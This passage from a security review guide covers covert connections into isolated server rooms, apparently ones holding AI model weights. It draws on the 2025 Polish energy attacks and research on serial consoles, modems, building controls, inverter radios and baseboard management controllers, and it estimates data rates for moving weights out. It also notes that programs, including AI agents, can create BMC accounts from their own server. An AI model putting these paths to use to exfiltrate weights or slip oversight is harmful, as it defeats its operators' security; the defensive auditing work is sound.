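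Ten years later, attackers treated serial equipment in Poland much the same way. On 29 December 2025 they struck at least 30 wind and solar farms. Each farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, where a remote terminal unit (RTU) reports to the regional grid operator and carries out its commands. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, explains that grid operators typically require this traffic to pass over a serial link. This makes it harder for an attacker who has taken over a substation to get into the operator's network. Serial device servers provide this link where the other equipment needs an ordinary network connection.

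The attackers got in through a combined firewall and VPN device at each site, not over the serial links. Anyone on the internet could reach the device, and it required only a password. Once inside, the attackers damaged the RTUs, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware, which cut the farms off from the grid operators. They also reset the serial device servers, which still had their factory passwords, and changed the settings so that staff could not reach them. Electricity generation continued throughout.

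CERT Polska described no case in which the attackers crossed a serial link into a grid operator's control system. This mildly supports the rule, although the attackers may never have tried. The weaknesses that mattered were much more ordinary. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* relays official US advice to change default passwords immediately and require suppliers to do so in future.

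On the same day, the attackers tried to wipe computers at a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. Security software stopped the wiping program on more than 100 machines. The attackers had spent months collecting passwords and information about industrial systems there. They also used stolen passwords to download emails and files about control systems from victims' cloud accounts. The data left over ordinary internet connections, so we can learn little about isolated systems from the theft.

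### A second socket on the router

A smaller Polish heat plant, supplying about 50,000 residents, stopped working properly that morning too. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the plant assumed one of them had made a mistake. It reported the failure only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and spent more than three months investigating anyway.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attack back to a wind farm. The farm's cellular router, which connects equipment through the mobile phone network, had a serial connection to the RTU, as the grid operator required. It also had an Ethernet connection for administration, which no requirement covered. That connection led to the network behind the firewall that the attackers already controlled.

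The attackers got from the router onto a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Nobody could reach this network directly from the internet, but a configuration error let any device on it contact any other. One was a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password and could reach the plant's control network. The attackers explored the plant for about a week, then shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. They also disabled seven serial device servers and three network switches. Staff restarted the plant quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

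The recovery destroyed some of the evidence. To get the plant running, operators restored the damaged controllers to their factory settings, which erased the logs. The attackers had also damaged the controller they had come through, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it.

CERT Polska believed that nobody had seen an attack through a private mobile network before. It found that the same configuration error was common in Poland and thought it was widespread elsewhere. Its recommendations included stopping devices on such a network from contacting each other, restricting what can pass from the network into a plant, and monitoring that traffic. An organisation that cannot check how somebody else has configured a private network should trust that network no more than the internet.

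### How often a slow line was the way in

The seven cases below leave out the large Polish heat plant, where the attackers used ordinary internet access to an office network.

| Case | Way across | Why a list could miss it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Consultant's leased line | One team knew of the risk and another did not | Hours |
| US classified networks, 2008 | USB drives | Network diagrams do not include drives | Unknown |
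| Stuxnet, 2010 | USB drives | Network diagrams do not include drives | About a year |
| Ukraine, 2015 | VPN with stolen passwords | Everyone regarded it as approved | Six months or more |
| GoldenJackal at the embassy, 2019 | USB drives | Network diagrams do not include drives | More than two years |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | VPN without a second login check | Everyone regarded it as approved | About three weeks |
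| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private mobile network | The rules covered only the router's serial side | 11 days |

Three of the seven cases depended on removable media, two on approved remote access, one on a supplier's line and one on a private network that its users trusted too much. None depended on a slow serial line. In three cases, attackers disabled serial converters to delay repairs, but they reached the converters over an ordinary network.

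On this evidence, a reviewer with one day should look at drives and remote access first. But the numbers are small, and they come from published cases, not a random sample of break-ins. They also reflect what attackers found easiest more than what serial lines can do. An attacker who can log in through a VPN has no reason to use a console cable. If the operator removes the VPN and bans drives, the next attacker will have to consider whatever paths remain.

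Five of the seven cases disrupted equipment, which takes far less data than stealing a model, so they are poor evidence about theft. The two spying cases give no usable rate either, because the officials who dealt with Agent.btz found no sign that documents had left, and ESET's description of the embassy attack gives no total for the files taken.

A 1-terabyte drive carried across the air gap once a week can move an average of about 13 Mbit/s, roughly 140 times the payload rate of a serial line set to 115,200 bit/s. Malware hiding on an employee's drive would probably have to take much less data to avoid notice, but an insider who owns the drive would not face that limit.

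The record also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Security companies learn about new malware largely from reports that their products send from customers' computers, and ESET pointed out that air-gapped machines send none. Some of the frameworks in its survey had been active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knew of three of the 17 only from leaked documents and had never found working copies of them.

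Sabotage is easier to notice than theft because something stops working, yet staff at the smaller Polish plant still mistook it for a contractor's error. Copying an encryption key over a console line would cause no outage, and if nobody logged that line, investigators would have nothing to examine later. The absence of serial lines from the published cases is therefore weak evidence that those lines are safe, particularly for small secrets.

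### Making the inventory

Somebody already knew about many of the missed connections. CISA wrote that such entry points were often functions that were "forgotten, unnoticed, or simply disregarded". No single inventory method would have found them all, so the reviewer should combine several.

The first is to trace the cables, starting from the equipment, not the diagram. The reviewer should follow each cable to its far end and account for every socket on every device, including empty ones, and any antenna or SIM card. On the wind farm's router, this would have revealed the Ethernet connection beside the approved serial one. The trace also has to go beyond the room. At Davis-Besse, the consultant's line ended at the corporate network, so an engineer who checked only the plant's own cables would have missed it. A trace can reasonably stop where it reaches something the operator already treats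 as hostile.

Inspecting cables doesn't show how people use drives or what habits they have, so the reviewer also has to ask the maintenance staff. Asking how they work is more useful than asking whether they follow the rules. Useful questions include how they get into a machine that fails at three in the morning, how an update reaches the room, where the drive goes afterwards, and which suppliers can connect and with whose equipment. The US military discovered how much its officers depended on USB drives only when it banned them.

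The reviewer should put these questions separately to the IT team, the people who run the power and cooling, and the outside contractors. At Davis-Besse, the IT staff had handled the warning about outside connections and the plant's engineers had never heard of it, so a reviewer who met with only one manager could easily have been told there was no problem.

The next step is to compare the drawings with the equipment in the room. A device missing from the drawings may have a connection that nobody approved, and somebody may have moved a device missing from the room and connected it elsewhere. The comparison should also cover software settings. Inspecting the Polish heat plant's cabling would not have revealed that other sites could contact its controller, because the connection was by radio and the error was in the configuration of a network that the grid operator managed. For any outside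 network, the reviewer needs to see the settings or assume that everything on that network can reach the site's equipment.

SANS and E-ISAC recommended asking why each trusted connection exists and removing it unless the need outweighs the risk. In Ukraine, asking this about the VPN would have been more useful than listing it as approved, which would have changed nothing. For each connection that stays, the reviewer should record its purpose, the person responsible for it, when someone last used it and whether it still has a factory password.

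CISA advised operators who want a connection only for monitoring to use a data diode, hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction, and not to rely on a "read only" setting in software. A cooling sensor that sends readings through a diode may look identical on a diagram to one that sends them through a configurable controller. The inventory's entry for direction should list the second connection as two-way, whatever the controller's current settings.

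The operator then has to keep the list up to date. A new cooling supplier or a replacement router can add a connection in an afternoon, so the operator should repeat the same checks after every change of equipment or contractor.

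## Checking serial lines, maintenance consoles and building controls

An inventory of a server room may list dozens of serial consoles, each of which provides a text screen and keyboard for one machine over a serial line. The machine sends each character down the cable as a short run of bits. A terminal or laptop at the other end displays the characters and sends back whatever the administrator types. The console doesn't need a network or a working operating system on the machine.

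When a machine starts, its console shows the results of the hardware checks, then messages from the boot loader (the small program that loads the operating system), then the system's start-up messages and finally a login prompt. If the machine crashes, the last errors usually appear there too. The console can also accept input before the operating system has loaded, when the system's passwords don't yet apply. In *Mind the Gap*, a talk on how separated networks end up joined, Moore (2026) pointed out that a serial line bypasses every rule that filters network traffic.

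Operators keep consoles because they work when other connections have failed. An engineer who makes a mistake in a firewall's settings can lose the network connection needed to correct it, and can then use the console instead.

Much of the other equipment in a building also uses serial lines. In *We'll eat your serial for breakfast*, Dashevskyi and La Spina (2026) report that more than half of industrial control systems still rely on serial protocols. Most of this equipment works well, and replacing it would require long shutdowns and be very expensive. Some owners must also use a serial link for security reasons, as the Polish wind farms did.

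### Why people trust a serial line

People usually trust a serial line because it is slow and local, and because other networks can't route traffic onto it. Even if all three are true when an engineer installs the cable, they can all be false a year later.

A low data rate protects model weights reasonably well, but it doesn't protect a key or stop an incoming command. Dashevskyi and La Spina listed a 2016 case in which malware called Industroyer sent malicious commands to remote terminal units through serial ports. A firewall's console is a particular worry because the person using it can change the rules for a much faster connection.

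A serial line is local only if someone has to be physically at its far end to use it. If the cable ends in a device with a network port, anyone who can reach that device over the network may be able to use the line.

A bare serial line carries no network addresses, so traffic from elsewhere can't be routed to it. A converter that connects the line to a network removes this protection. Kennedy (2016) explained in *R7-2016-01*, an advisory about a flaw in a Moxa converter's login, that such a device acts as a bridge, so the old equipment behind it appears on the network like any other device. That equipment may have no password, since its designers could assume that anyone connected to it was in the room.

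Even a password may not protect a serial port. In *Serial Offenders*, a 2013 study for the security company Rapid7, Moore noted that there is no such thing as disconnecting from a serial port, so if an administrator unplugs a laptop without logging out, the next person to connect may get the same session. Some equipment ends idle sessions after a while, but other equipment stays logged in until someone logs out. Moore found television equipment on the internet that required a password unless its staff had left it logged in.

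### How a local line becomes a remote one

The usual first step is to check the console server, which gathers the serial consoles of a whole cabinet. In a 2026 talk, Moore gave 32 and 48 lines as common sizes and described one login as "physical-equivalent access to every device in the cabinet". The reviewer should ask for a list of ports and what each one connects to, a list of accounts, and a month of logs. The reviewer should also check which network the console server is on and whether the machines running AI agents can reach its login page.

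It is a bad sign if a device is described as "only on the management network" but nobody can say what else is on that network. Shared administrator accounts and missing logs are also bad signs. The SANS Internet Storm Center found that even console servers often lacked decent logging or alerting. runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* warns that management tools often have weaker security than the systems they control. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category, because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. Console servers belong in that category for the same reason.

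Staff can also create remote access by attaching a pocket-sized IP KVM, which puts a machine's screen, keyboard and mouse on a network. Moore noted that the newer ones cost less than most organisations' threshold for purchase approval, so the reviewer should look for them behind the racks as well as in the purchasing records.

The reviewer should next look for serial device servers, which connect serial lines to an ordinary network. For each one, the reviewer should ask for the model, firmware version and date of the last update, and ask who can reach its settings and whether the serial port itself requires a login. Dashevskyi and La Spina, of the security company Forescout, found that these devices were complete Linux computers with much the same weaknesses as routers and firewalls. "It's just a converter" is a bad answer, because an operator who thinks of the device that way has probably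 never patched it.

A dial-up modem answers calls on a telephone line, and a cellular modem has a SIM card and an antenna. Operators install them so that engineers can connect when the main network is down, and Moore described cellular backup links as common on console servers. A cellular link goes through the mobile carrier, so its traffic bypasses the organisation's own firewall. The reviewer should ask for the SIM or telephone bill, the list of people who can connect, and the date of the last test.

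A modem kept for emergencies is safer if it has no power until someone on site switches it on and records the time. Otherwise, it has to be listening for calls before any emergency happens. If nobody knows who pays the bill for the line, the reviewer should assume that nobody is watching the connection either.

The last step may be documented only in a supplier's support contract. The contract can include a tunnel, an encrypted connection that starts inside the customer's network and stays open for the supplier's engineers. Moore observed that such tunnels and cellular gateways appear in contracts but not in the firewall's rules, and that the customer can't remove one without losing a service it has paid for. The reviewer should read the contract, then ask which of the supplier's staff can connect, who approves each session and whether anyone records it. An assurance that the tunnel only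 connects outwards is not enough, since an open tunnel carries commands in both directions.

### What internet surveys have found

Moore's 2013 study used internet scan data from the search engine Shodan, Internet Census 2012 and a private project called Critical.IO. Moore identified serial servers mainly from their replies to a standard monitoring query. More than 114,000 devices made by Digi or Lantronix replied to this query. Over 95,000 of these were Digi devices on mobile connections, with no firewall in front of them.

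Moore also found about 13,000 serial ports that led to a command prompt where somebody was already logged in. They included all 16 ports on one server. According to The Register's *Serial killer hack threat to gas pipes, traffic lights, power plants* (2013), the exposed equipment ranged from medical systems to traffic lights. Moore recommended requiring a login on the serial port itself, ending idle sessions automatically and sending logs to another machine.

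| Survey | What it counted | Result | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore for Rapid7, 2013 | Serial servers from two makers | Over 114,000 | Superseded as a current figure |
| Moore, June 2025 | IP KVMs | About 1,000 | Superseded by the 2026 scan |
| Moore, March 2026 | IP KVMs | Just over 1,300 | Current |
| Forescout, April 2026 | Serial converters from major makers | Close to 20,000 | Current |
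| Moore's *Mind the Gap*, 2026 | Gateways to building and industrial equipment | 6,611, with 101,933 devices behind them | Current |

The two KVM counts come from *Researchers disclose vulnerabilities in IP KVMs from 4 manufacturers* (2026). In it, Moore, now head of runZero, warned that an attacker who controls a KVM can often take over the attached machine, even if that machine is otherwise secure.

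Moore's 2013 figure of 114,000 is not a current count of serial servers on the internet. Comparing it with Forescout's 2026 figures doesn't show that exposure fell by more than 80%, because Moore and Forescout looked at different sets of makers and identified the devices in different ways. Forescout's figures are also imprecise. Dashevskyi and La Spina gave close to 20,000, while Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) refers to tens of thousands. The company added that owners often expose these devices by accident, and that an exposed device doesn't necessarily have any of the newly discovered flaws.

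An internet scan can't detect equipment inside an isolated room. Dashevskyi and La Spina estimate that there are millions of converters on internal networks, but they don't explain the estimate. The surveys are good evidence that people often make serial lines reachable from outside by accident, but they don't measure how often this happens where the operator is trying to prevent it.

Forescout's research on flaws is more directly useful, because a converter has the same firmware wherever it is. The researchers found 22 new flaws (23 according to the talk's slides) in three devices from Lantronix and Silex, and some let an attacker take full control. Forescout also ran an automatic analysis of firmware from several makers and reported that the average image had 2,255 known flaws in the Linux kernel and 212 in other components, with ready-made exploits available for 89 of them. These totals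 somewhat overstate the danger, since a known flaw may be in code that the device never uses.

In the laboratory, the researchers connected a serial thermometer to a monitoring screen through a converter. The room stayed at 24 °C, but after they took over the converter, the screen showed the temperature swinging between −40 °C and +40 °C. They noted that an attacker could also make an unstable reading look steady, which in a room full of AI servers could hide a cooling failure until machines began to shut down. They did not test whether the attack could steal data. The attacker must already have reached the converter's network, in their scenario through a firewall or router exposed to the internet.

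Forescout advised owners to install the makers' updates, let each converter communicate only with the equipment that needs it, and watch for unusual traffic to or from the converters. The researchers found converter models, internal network addresses and photographs of installations in public documents, so the reviewer should check what the operator and its contractors have published in tenders and case studies.

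### Power, cooling, fire and doors

Building equipment often combines an old serial line with a newer network connection. In a common arrangement, one gateway has an address on the ordinary network, and a serial cable behind it links many controllers. Only the gateway is visible to a firewall. Moore's 2026 scan found 6,611 gateways, with an average of 15 devices behind each. Some gateways lead to hundreds of devices, including chillers, valves, doors and fire suppression systems. BACnet, a common protocol for building controls, was used by 5,006 of the gateways, and the rest used an industrial protocol.

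An inventory that lists "one cooling gateway" is therefore incomplete. The reviewer needs the list of everything behind it.

Operators can't always fix the problems they find. Moore's 2013 list of internet-facing products built with Digi's components included a network card from Tripp Lite, which makes backup power supplies, and an interface board from Stulz, which makes data centre cooling systems. Products of this kind often had a factory password the owner could not change and a discovery service the owner could not turn off. The list is too old to describe current models, but the reviewer should still ask whether the owner can change every password and disable every service. If not, the operator has to cut the device off from other networks or replace it.

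| Equipment | What someone with access could do | What the reviewer asks for | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup supplies and power strips | Switch off servers | Every network card and radio, including inactive ones | "The manual doesn't mention a radio" |
| Cooling controllers | Stop the cooling or falsify temperatures | Everything behind the gateway, and where its network port leads | "It's on its own line" |
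| Fire alarms | Set off an evacuation, or stop a real alarm | How the alarm reaches the monitoring company, and whether anyone can connect back | "The law says it has to call out" |
| Door systems | Unlock the room or issue a badge | Who can add a badge, and from where | "The landlord looks after that" |

In 2013, Google gave an answer close to "It's on its own line" after Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, of the security company Cylance, got into the building management system of its Wharf 7 office in Sydney over the internet. The system ran Tridium's Niagara AX software, and iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system* describes how the two obtained its top-level password. Tridium had issued patches for the flaws the year before. According to Threatpost, the researchers said the device had access to the heating, air conditioning and alarm panel.

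ControlTrends' *Niagara Security Patches Get Them Done Tridium Hackers Hit Google's Australia Office* reproduces a Google spokesman's statement to Wired that the system was on a dedicated line, with no connection to the corporate network or any other automation system. If he was right, the intruders could not have reached Google's computers by that route. But the dedicated line still led to the internet, which left the building's own controls exposed. In a data centre, control of the cooling would be serious even without access to anything else.

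An outside contractor appears to have set the system up, and Rios and McCorkle called this a classic example of what goes wrong when contractors connect building controls to the internet and don't patch them. Rios told the BBC's *Tomorrow's Buildings* that the work was "very simple" once you understand how such systems operate. Threatpost also reported about 25,000 similarly vulnerable systems exposed to the internet. That figure is too old to use, and Moore's count of 5,006 BACnet gateways doesn't replace it because the two cover different products.

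### Undocumented radios in power equipment

A reviewer who only followed cables would miss a radio inside a power unit. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. An inverter converts direct current from panels or batteries into the alternating current most equipment uses. The report, which TechCentral carried, relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found.

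Schneier (2025), a security writer, called the original Reuters story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*. That September, TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) described a US highway agency's note about undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. Uri Sadot, who runs a solar security company, told pv magazine that nearly six months after the Reuters story, nobody had published a documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio. Sadot had himself warned in that story about attacks on large numbers of home inverters, but he argued that manufacturers didn't need a hidden radio because they already service many inverters over the internet.

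The best evidence so far comes from the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that in two cases the communications differed from the documentation, and that the department judged both differences unintentional and not malicious. Thirty inverters are too few to rule out a rare implant, especially one aimed at a particular customer. Still, two mismatches in thirty are enough to matter to a reviewer, who has to know about every radio, whatever its purpose. The department explained that documents often list only the communication features that the maker has activated, so they can omit a radio that is present but switched off.

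US agencies have nevertheless acted on the concern. In late January 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) advised railways to treat inverters and battery management systems as networked OT, "not as passive appliances", and to remove communication devices they don't use. In July, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk, so new models can't get the approval they need for sale. In August, FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to connected inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, reasoning that the risk from others is generally local.

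That reasoning doesn't help someone protecting one room, who has only the local risk to deal with. A backup power supply that never feeds the grid seems to fall outside the FCC's definition, so its absence from the list doesn't show whether it has a radio. The reviewer should ask the maker for a written list of every communication part, active or not. For the most sensitive rooms, the operator should also have an engineer open a sample unit and compare it with the maker's list.

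### A console server in an "air-gapped" room

In a hypothetical review, an operator describes the room from the earlier example as air-gapped and provides a diagram showing no outside connections. The reviewer follows the cables and finds a console server with 16 of its 48 ports in use. Those ports connect to twelve servers, two network switches, a power strip, and the firewall that controls the room's approved outputs. A thin cable also runs from the console server to a small antenna above the racks.

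The network team explains that this is an emergency backup modem, which the equipment supplier looks after. The support contract requires the supplier to start work on any failure within four hours, at any time of day, and the supplier installed the modem to meet that deadline. Its engineers share one password. The modem isn't on the diagram because nobody on the operator's side thought of it as theirs.

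The reviewer asks the supplier for the SIM's bill, which shows 40 megabytes of traffic last month, although the operator recorded no failures. Automatic status checks could account for that, but 40 megabytes is also enough for more than 1,300 documents of 30 kilobytes each. The console server stores its logs only locally and overwrites them after a week, so nobody can tell what the traffic was.

The reviewer then opens each of the 16 consoles while the operator watches. Three of them, including the firewall's, show a command prompt without requiring a password, because an administrator never logged out.

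The lines' low speed offers little protection. All 16 run at 115,200 bit/s, for a total payload rate of about 1.5 Mbit/s, around 16 times the operator's cap of 1 gigabyte a day for the whole room. At that rate, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about nine weeks if the modem could keep up, compared with 2 years 9 months over a single line. Incoming access is a greater risk, because anyone with the supplier's password could change the firewall's rules or cut the power to the servers with a few typed commands.

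The room is not air-gapped. The reviewer records a two-way connection to a public mobile network, protected by one shared password, with no cap on traffic and no lasting logs.

The operator would lose little by doing without the modem, because the staff work next door and can walk to the console, although it would have to renegotiate the four-hour deadline. The operator objects that the modem has been used twice in three years and saved several hours of downtime each time. That would be a serious argument at an unstaffed site.

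The reviewer asks the operator to copy the remaining logs before anyone touches the console server, and then to disconnect the modem while the operator decides what to do. The supplier may well have installed the same equipment elsewhere, so the reviewer also asks the supplier to list every SIM it pays for at the operator's other sites.

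## Checking management controllers and debug ports

After the operator disconnects the modem, each of the twelve servers in the example room still has a second route to its console. This route runs through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) and bypasses the console server.

### A second computer in every server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and storage. It runs its own operating system, often a version of Linux, and keeps its own list of user accounts. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) called it "an always-on server attached to your server". It starts as soon as the machine has mains power, before the server starts, and keeps running after someone shuts the server down.

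With one BMC login, an administrator can use the server's screen, keyboard, power switch and serial console, replace firmware, or start the server from a disk image stored elsewhere. Security software on the server detects little or none of this.

Some BMCs have their own network port. Others share the server's ordinary port, so a reviewer tracing cables could easily record one connection where there are two. The firewall rules for that shared cable were probably written only for the server. Moore noted that on several makes an administrator can switch between the two arrangements with a command, so the reviewer has to check the setting as well as the cable.

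The BMC is also connected to the server inside the case. On some makes, software with administrator rights on the server can create a BMC account without needing a BMC password. A separate network still keeps outsiders away from the BMC, but it doesn't protect the BMC from programs on its own server, including an AI agent. runZero, Moore's company, overstated the problem when it concluded that network segmentation "means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus" (PCIe is a standard connection between a computer's internal components).

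A BMC's network port commonly runs at 1 Gbit/s, so it is not a slow interface either. The path from the server's memory to the BMC may be slower, but the few temperature readings that normally leave the port are not a measure of how much it could carry.

### Thousands of controllers on one network

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards institute, explains that AI data centres connect their BMCs to administrators' systems through out-of-band networks. A cluster of 16,000 AI chips, with eight per server, has 2,000 servers and at least 2,000 BMCs. If they all share one network without internal barriers, an intruder who controls one BMC can try to reach all the others.

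Operators also tend to buy servers in large identical batches, so a flaw in one BMC is probably present in the whole batch. The BMCs probably also share a password that the operator set once and copied to each.

Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres, because malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. An operator who wipes a server after a break-in may leave the intruder's software running in the baseboard management controller (BMC).

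The software that manages the fleet can also connect users to the BMCs. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a program that prepares physical servers for use. Anyone with permission to deploy a server directly through Ironic could send commands to that server's BMC. Updated versions fix this. Users could reach the BMC without a cable to the management network because Ironic already had access to both. Where agents can request machines for their own experiments, the reviewer should find out what the software handling those requests can do.

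### What researchers and intruders have found

NVIDIA's security researchers examined a BMC firmware package common in data centre servers, using only the firmware image and no source code. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits (programs that use a flaw to gain access or control). Some of the attacks needed a valid BMC login, but at least one did not.

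The team used the BMC to take control of the server's operating system without an account on it. The server's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only approved software, was off. Better settings would have helped, though the team also showed it could turn Secure Boot off through the BMC. The BMC's firmware lacked several protections that are standard on modern computers, which made the exploits easier to write. American Megatrends (AMI), which makes the firmware, developed patches, and NVIDIA published notices for its customers.

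NVIDIA's study was a laboratory test, but intruders have also attacked BMCs. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the BMC over a network get past its login. Eclypsium, the security company that discovered it, says in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC vulnerability on the list.

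SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* reports that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. An attacker could take over the server, change its firmware or damage the mainboard. AMI had released patches in March. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for action, three weeks after CISA listed the flaw as exploited. Servers in an isolated room would need the patch just as urgently, but someone would have to carry it in.

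The catalogue included the problem late. Moore's history includes ransomware that used BMCs in 2018 and iLOBleed, malicious BMC firmware that researchers found on HPE servers in 2021. iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks on command, and when an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, it faked the upgrade and stayed in place. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports that HP had patched the flaw used in those attacks four years earlier, but the owners of the affected machines had not installed the patch.

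Ars Technica reported mainly on two newer flaws in Supermicro BMCs, which the security company Binarly found after Supermicro had patched an earlier one. Binarly warned that the flaws could let malicious firmware persist across large numbers of servers, including in AI data centres, but it did not describe an attack on such a data centre.

In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Lava found more than 24,000 baseboard management controllers on the internet that gave out enough information for an attacker to guess passwords offline. The weakness is in IPMI, a remote server management protocol whose current version dates from 2004. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* describes AI infrastructure as particularly at risk. A vendor's article, *24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026), reports that researchers found ransom notes on some of the machines.

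Moore's scan the following month covered both the internet and company networks. Company networks are more like an isolated room, since outsiders can't reach them directly. Nearly all the devices the scan found on company networks were BMCs.

| Measure | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the scan | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Attacker needs no password, counting only flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
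| Attacker needs no password, counting Moore's new findings too | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Device gives out a password hash, which allows offline guessing | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because the internet total includes 27,796 decoys that researchers and defenders had set up to attract attackers, and Moore didn't test them. Without the decoys, the 22.9% becomes about 29%, the same as on company networks. The internal devices are still worse on the other two measures. Moore suggested this could be survivor bias, since the weakest machines on the internet may already have been attacked or taken offline. For an isolated room, this probably means that BMCs with little exposure to outsiders also get little maintenance.

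TechSpot's report on the talk gives slightly different totals and lists up to 75,000 BMCs on the internet with the old password weakness. Moore's slides give about 23,000, close to Lava's count, so the lower figure is safer to use. These percentages don't show how many BMCs in a given cluster are vulnerable. In a fleet of identical servers, nearly all or nearly none are likely to be.

Moore confirmed 123 flaws, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Most required a valid login, but Moore demonstrated four attacks that did not, on software from three makers. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, including Dell's, HPE's and Supermicro's. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero post with the same title as the talk, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, the open-source firmware on which NVIDIA and others base their own. Until patches arrive, the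 defence is to restrict who can reach the BMC and monitor the remaining connections.

The research used 38 billion AI model tokens in one month. Moore knew of only one other published finding in the core of the IPMI protocol since 2013, and this scarcity seems to have been due more to a lack of attention than to sound code. An operator who patches BMCs once a year will probably fall behind on security fixes.

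### PLATINUM and serial over LAN

The best-documented case of intruders communicating through a management path involved Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT), an ordinary office feature that lets administrators control workstations remotely through a small processor in the chipset. AMT does much the same job as a BMC and also offers serial over LAN.

In June 2017, Microsoft reported that a group it called PLATINUM had built a file-transfer tool that used this feature. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers, all in organisations in Southeast Asia. The traffic bypassed the operating system, so a firewall running on the computer couldn't block it. The feature also worked with the operating system's networking turned off, as long as the machine was still physically connected to a network.

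PLATINUM needed a lot of access before it could use AMT, which is off by default and requires administrator rights to turn on. The intruders had either obtained those rights and set AMT up themselves or found it already running and acquired the password. Microsoft and Intel found no flaw in AMT. Colon's headline, *Attackers Abuse Intel Chip Management Feature to Load Malware*, is accurate, but readers could easily think the feature let the intruders in.

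The tool moved files within networks that PLATINUM had already broken into. Microsoft did not report it crossing an air gap or give a transfer rate. The case is good evidence that capable intruders will use a management path to avoid detection, but weak evidence about theft from isolated systems.

Microsoft said its security software could recognise the misuse on Windows. A network monitor outside the computer can also detect the traffic. In the example room, the staff terminals next door need this check as much as the servers do, because many business PCs come with AMT. The reviewer should ask for AMT to be off on every terminal, and for a way to confirm this without relying on the terminal's operating system.

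### What debug ports are for

A debug port lets an engineer examine a chip without help from the software running on it. The best-known type is JTAG, named after the Joint Test Action Group, which designed it in the 1980s to check that the chips on a finished circuit board were properly connected. Chip designers later used the same few wires for debugging. With full access, an engineer can stop a processor, read its memory and run a program one instruction at a time.

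Manufacturers use debug ports to test chips and boards and sometimes to load the first firmware. If a customer returns a faulty part, the port may be the only practical way to find out what went wrong. Manufacturers therefore usually lock the port rather than remove it.

A manufacturer can lock a debug port with a fuse, a tiny element in the chip that can be permanently changed once. Using a fuse to disable debugging gives strong protection, but the manufacturer then has trouble diagnosing the chip if it fails. The alternative is authentication, where the port opens only with the right cryptographic key. The chip can still be repaired, but the key becomes extremely valuable, particularly if it opens every chip of that model.

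Many chips combine the two methods. Fuses record whether the chip is being manufactured, in normal use or back for repair, and each stage permits different debug functions. Moving a chip to the repair stage normally requires authentication. In the published design of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, the chip erases its flash memory before it opens the debug functions for repair, and it can't return to normal service afterwards. Buyers of AI chips should ask whether theirs work the same way. If a repaired chip can go back into service, someone has to prove that its port is locked again.

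Makers of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, document only part of this publicly. NVIDIA offers attestation for its recent data centre GPUs, in which the chip produces a signed report on its firmware and settings. The verified results include a debug status. NVIDIA also documents a developer mode that enables profiling tools, and production machines shouldn't run in this mode. A status of "disabled" is useful, but the operator also needs to know who holds the unlocking keys, whether one key unlocks many chips and what happens at the repair centre. Makers generally share such details only under a confidentiality agreement, if at all, so the operator should ask for them before signing the purchase contract.

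### How physical access changes the risk

Someone normally has to touch the circuit board to use a JTAG port. At an assumed 10 Mbit/s, copying 1 terabyte through one would take about nine days, with the server open and equipment attached, which guards should notice. An intruder who can spend nine days beside an open server can probably also carry away a disk, so in a well-guarded room a debug port adds little to the risk of someone stealing the weights as a file.

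The port matters more for secrets that never reach a disk in readable form. If the operator encrypts the stored weights, the key still has to be in some chip's memory while the model runs. Copying the key takes a fraction of a second, so a visiting engineer with ten minutes at an open server is a serious concern.

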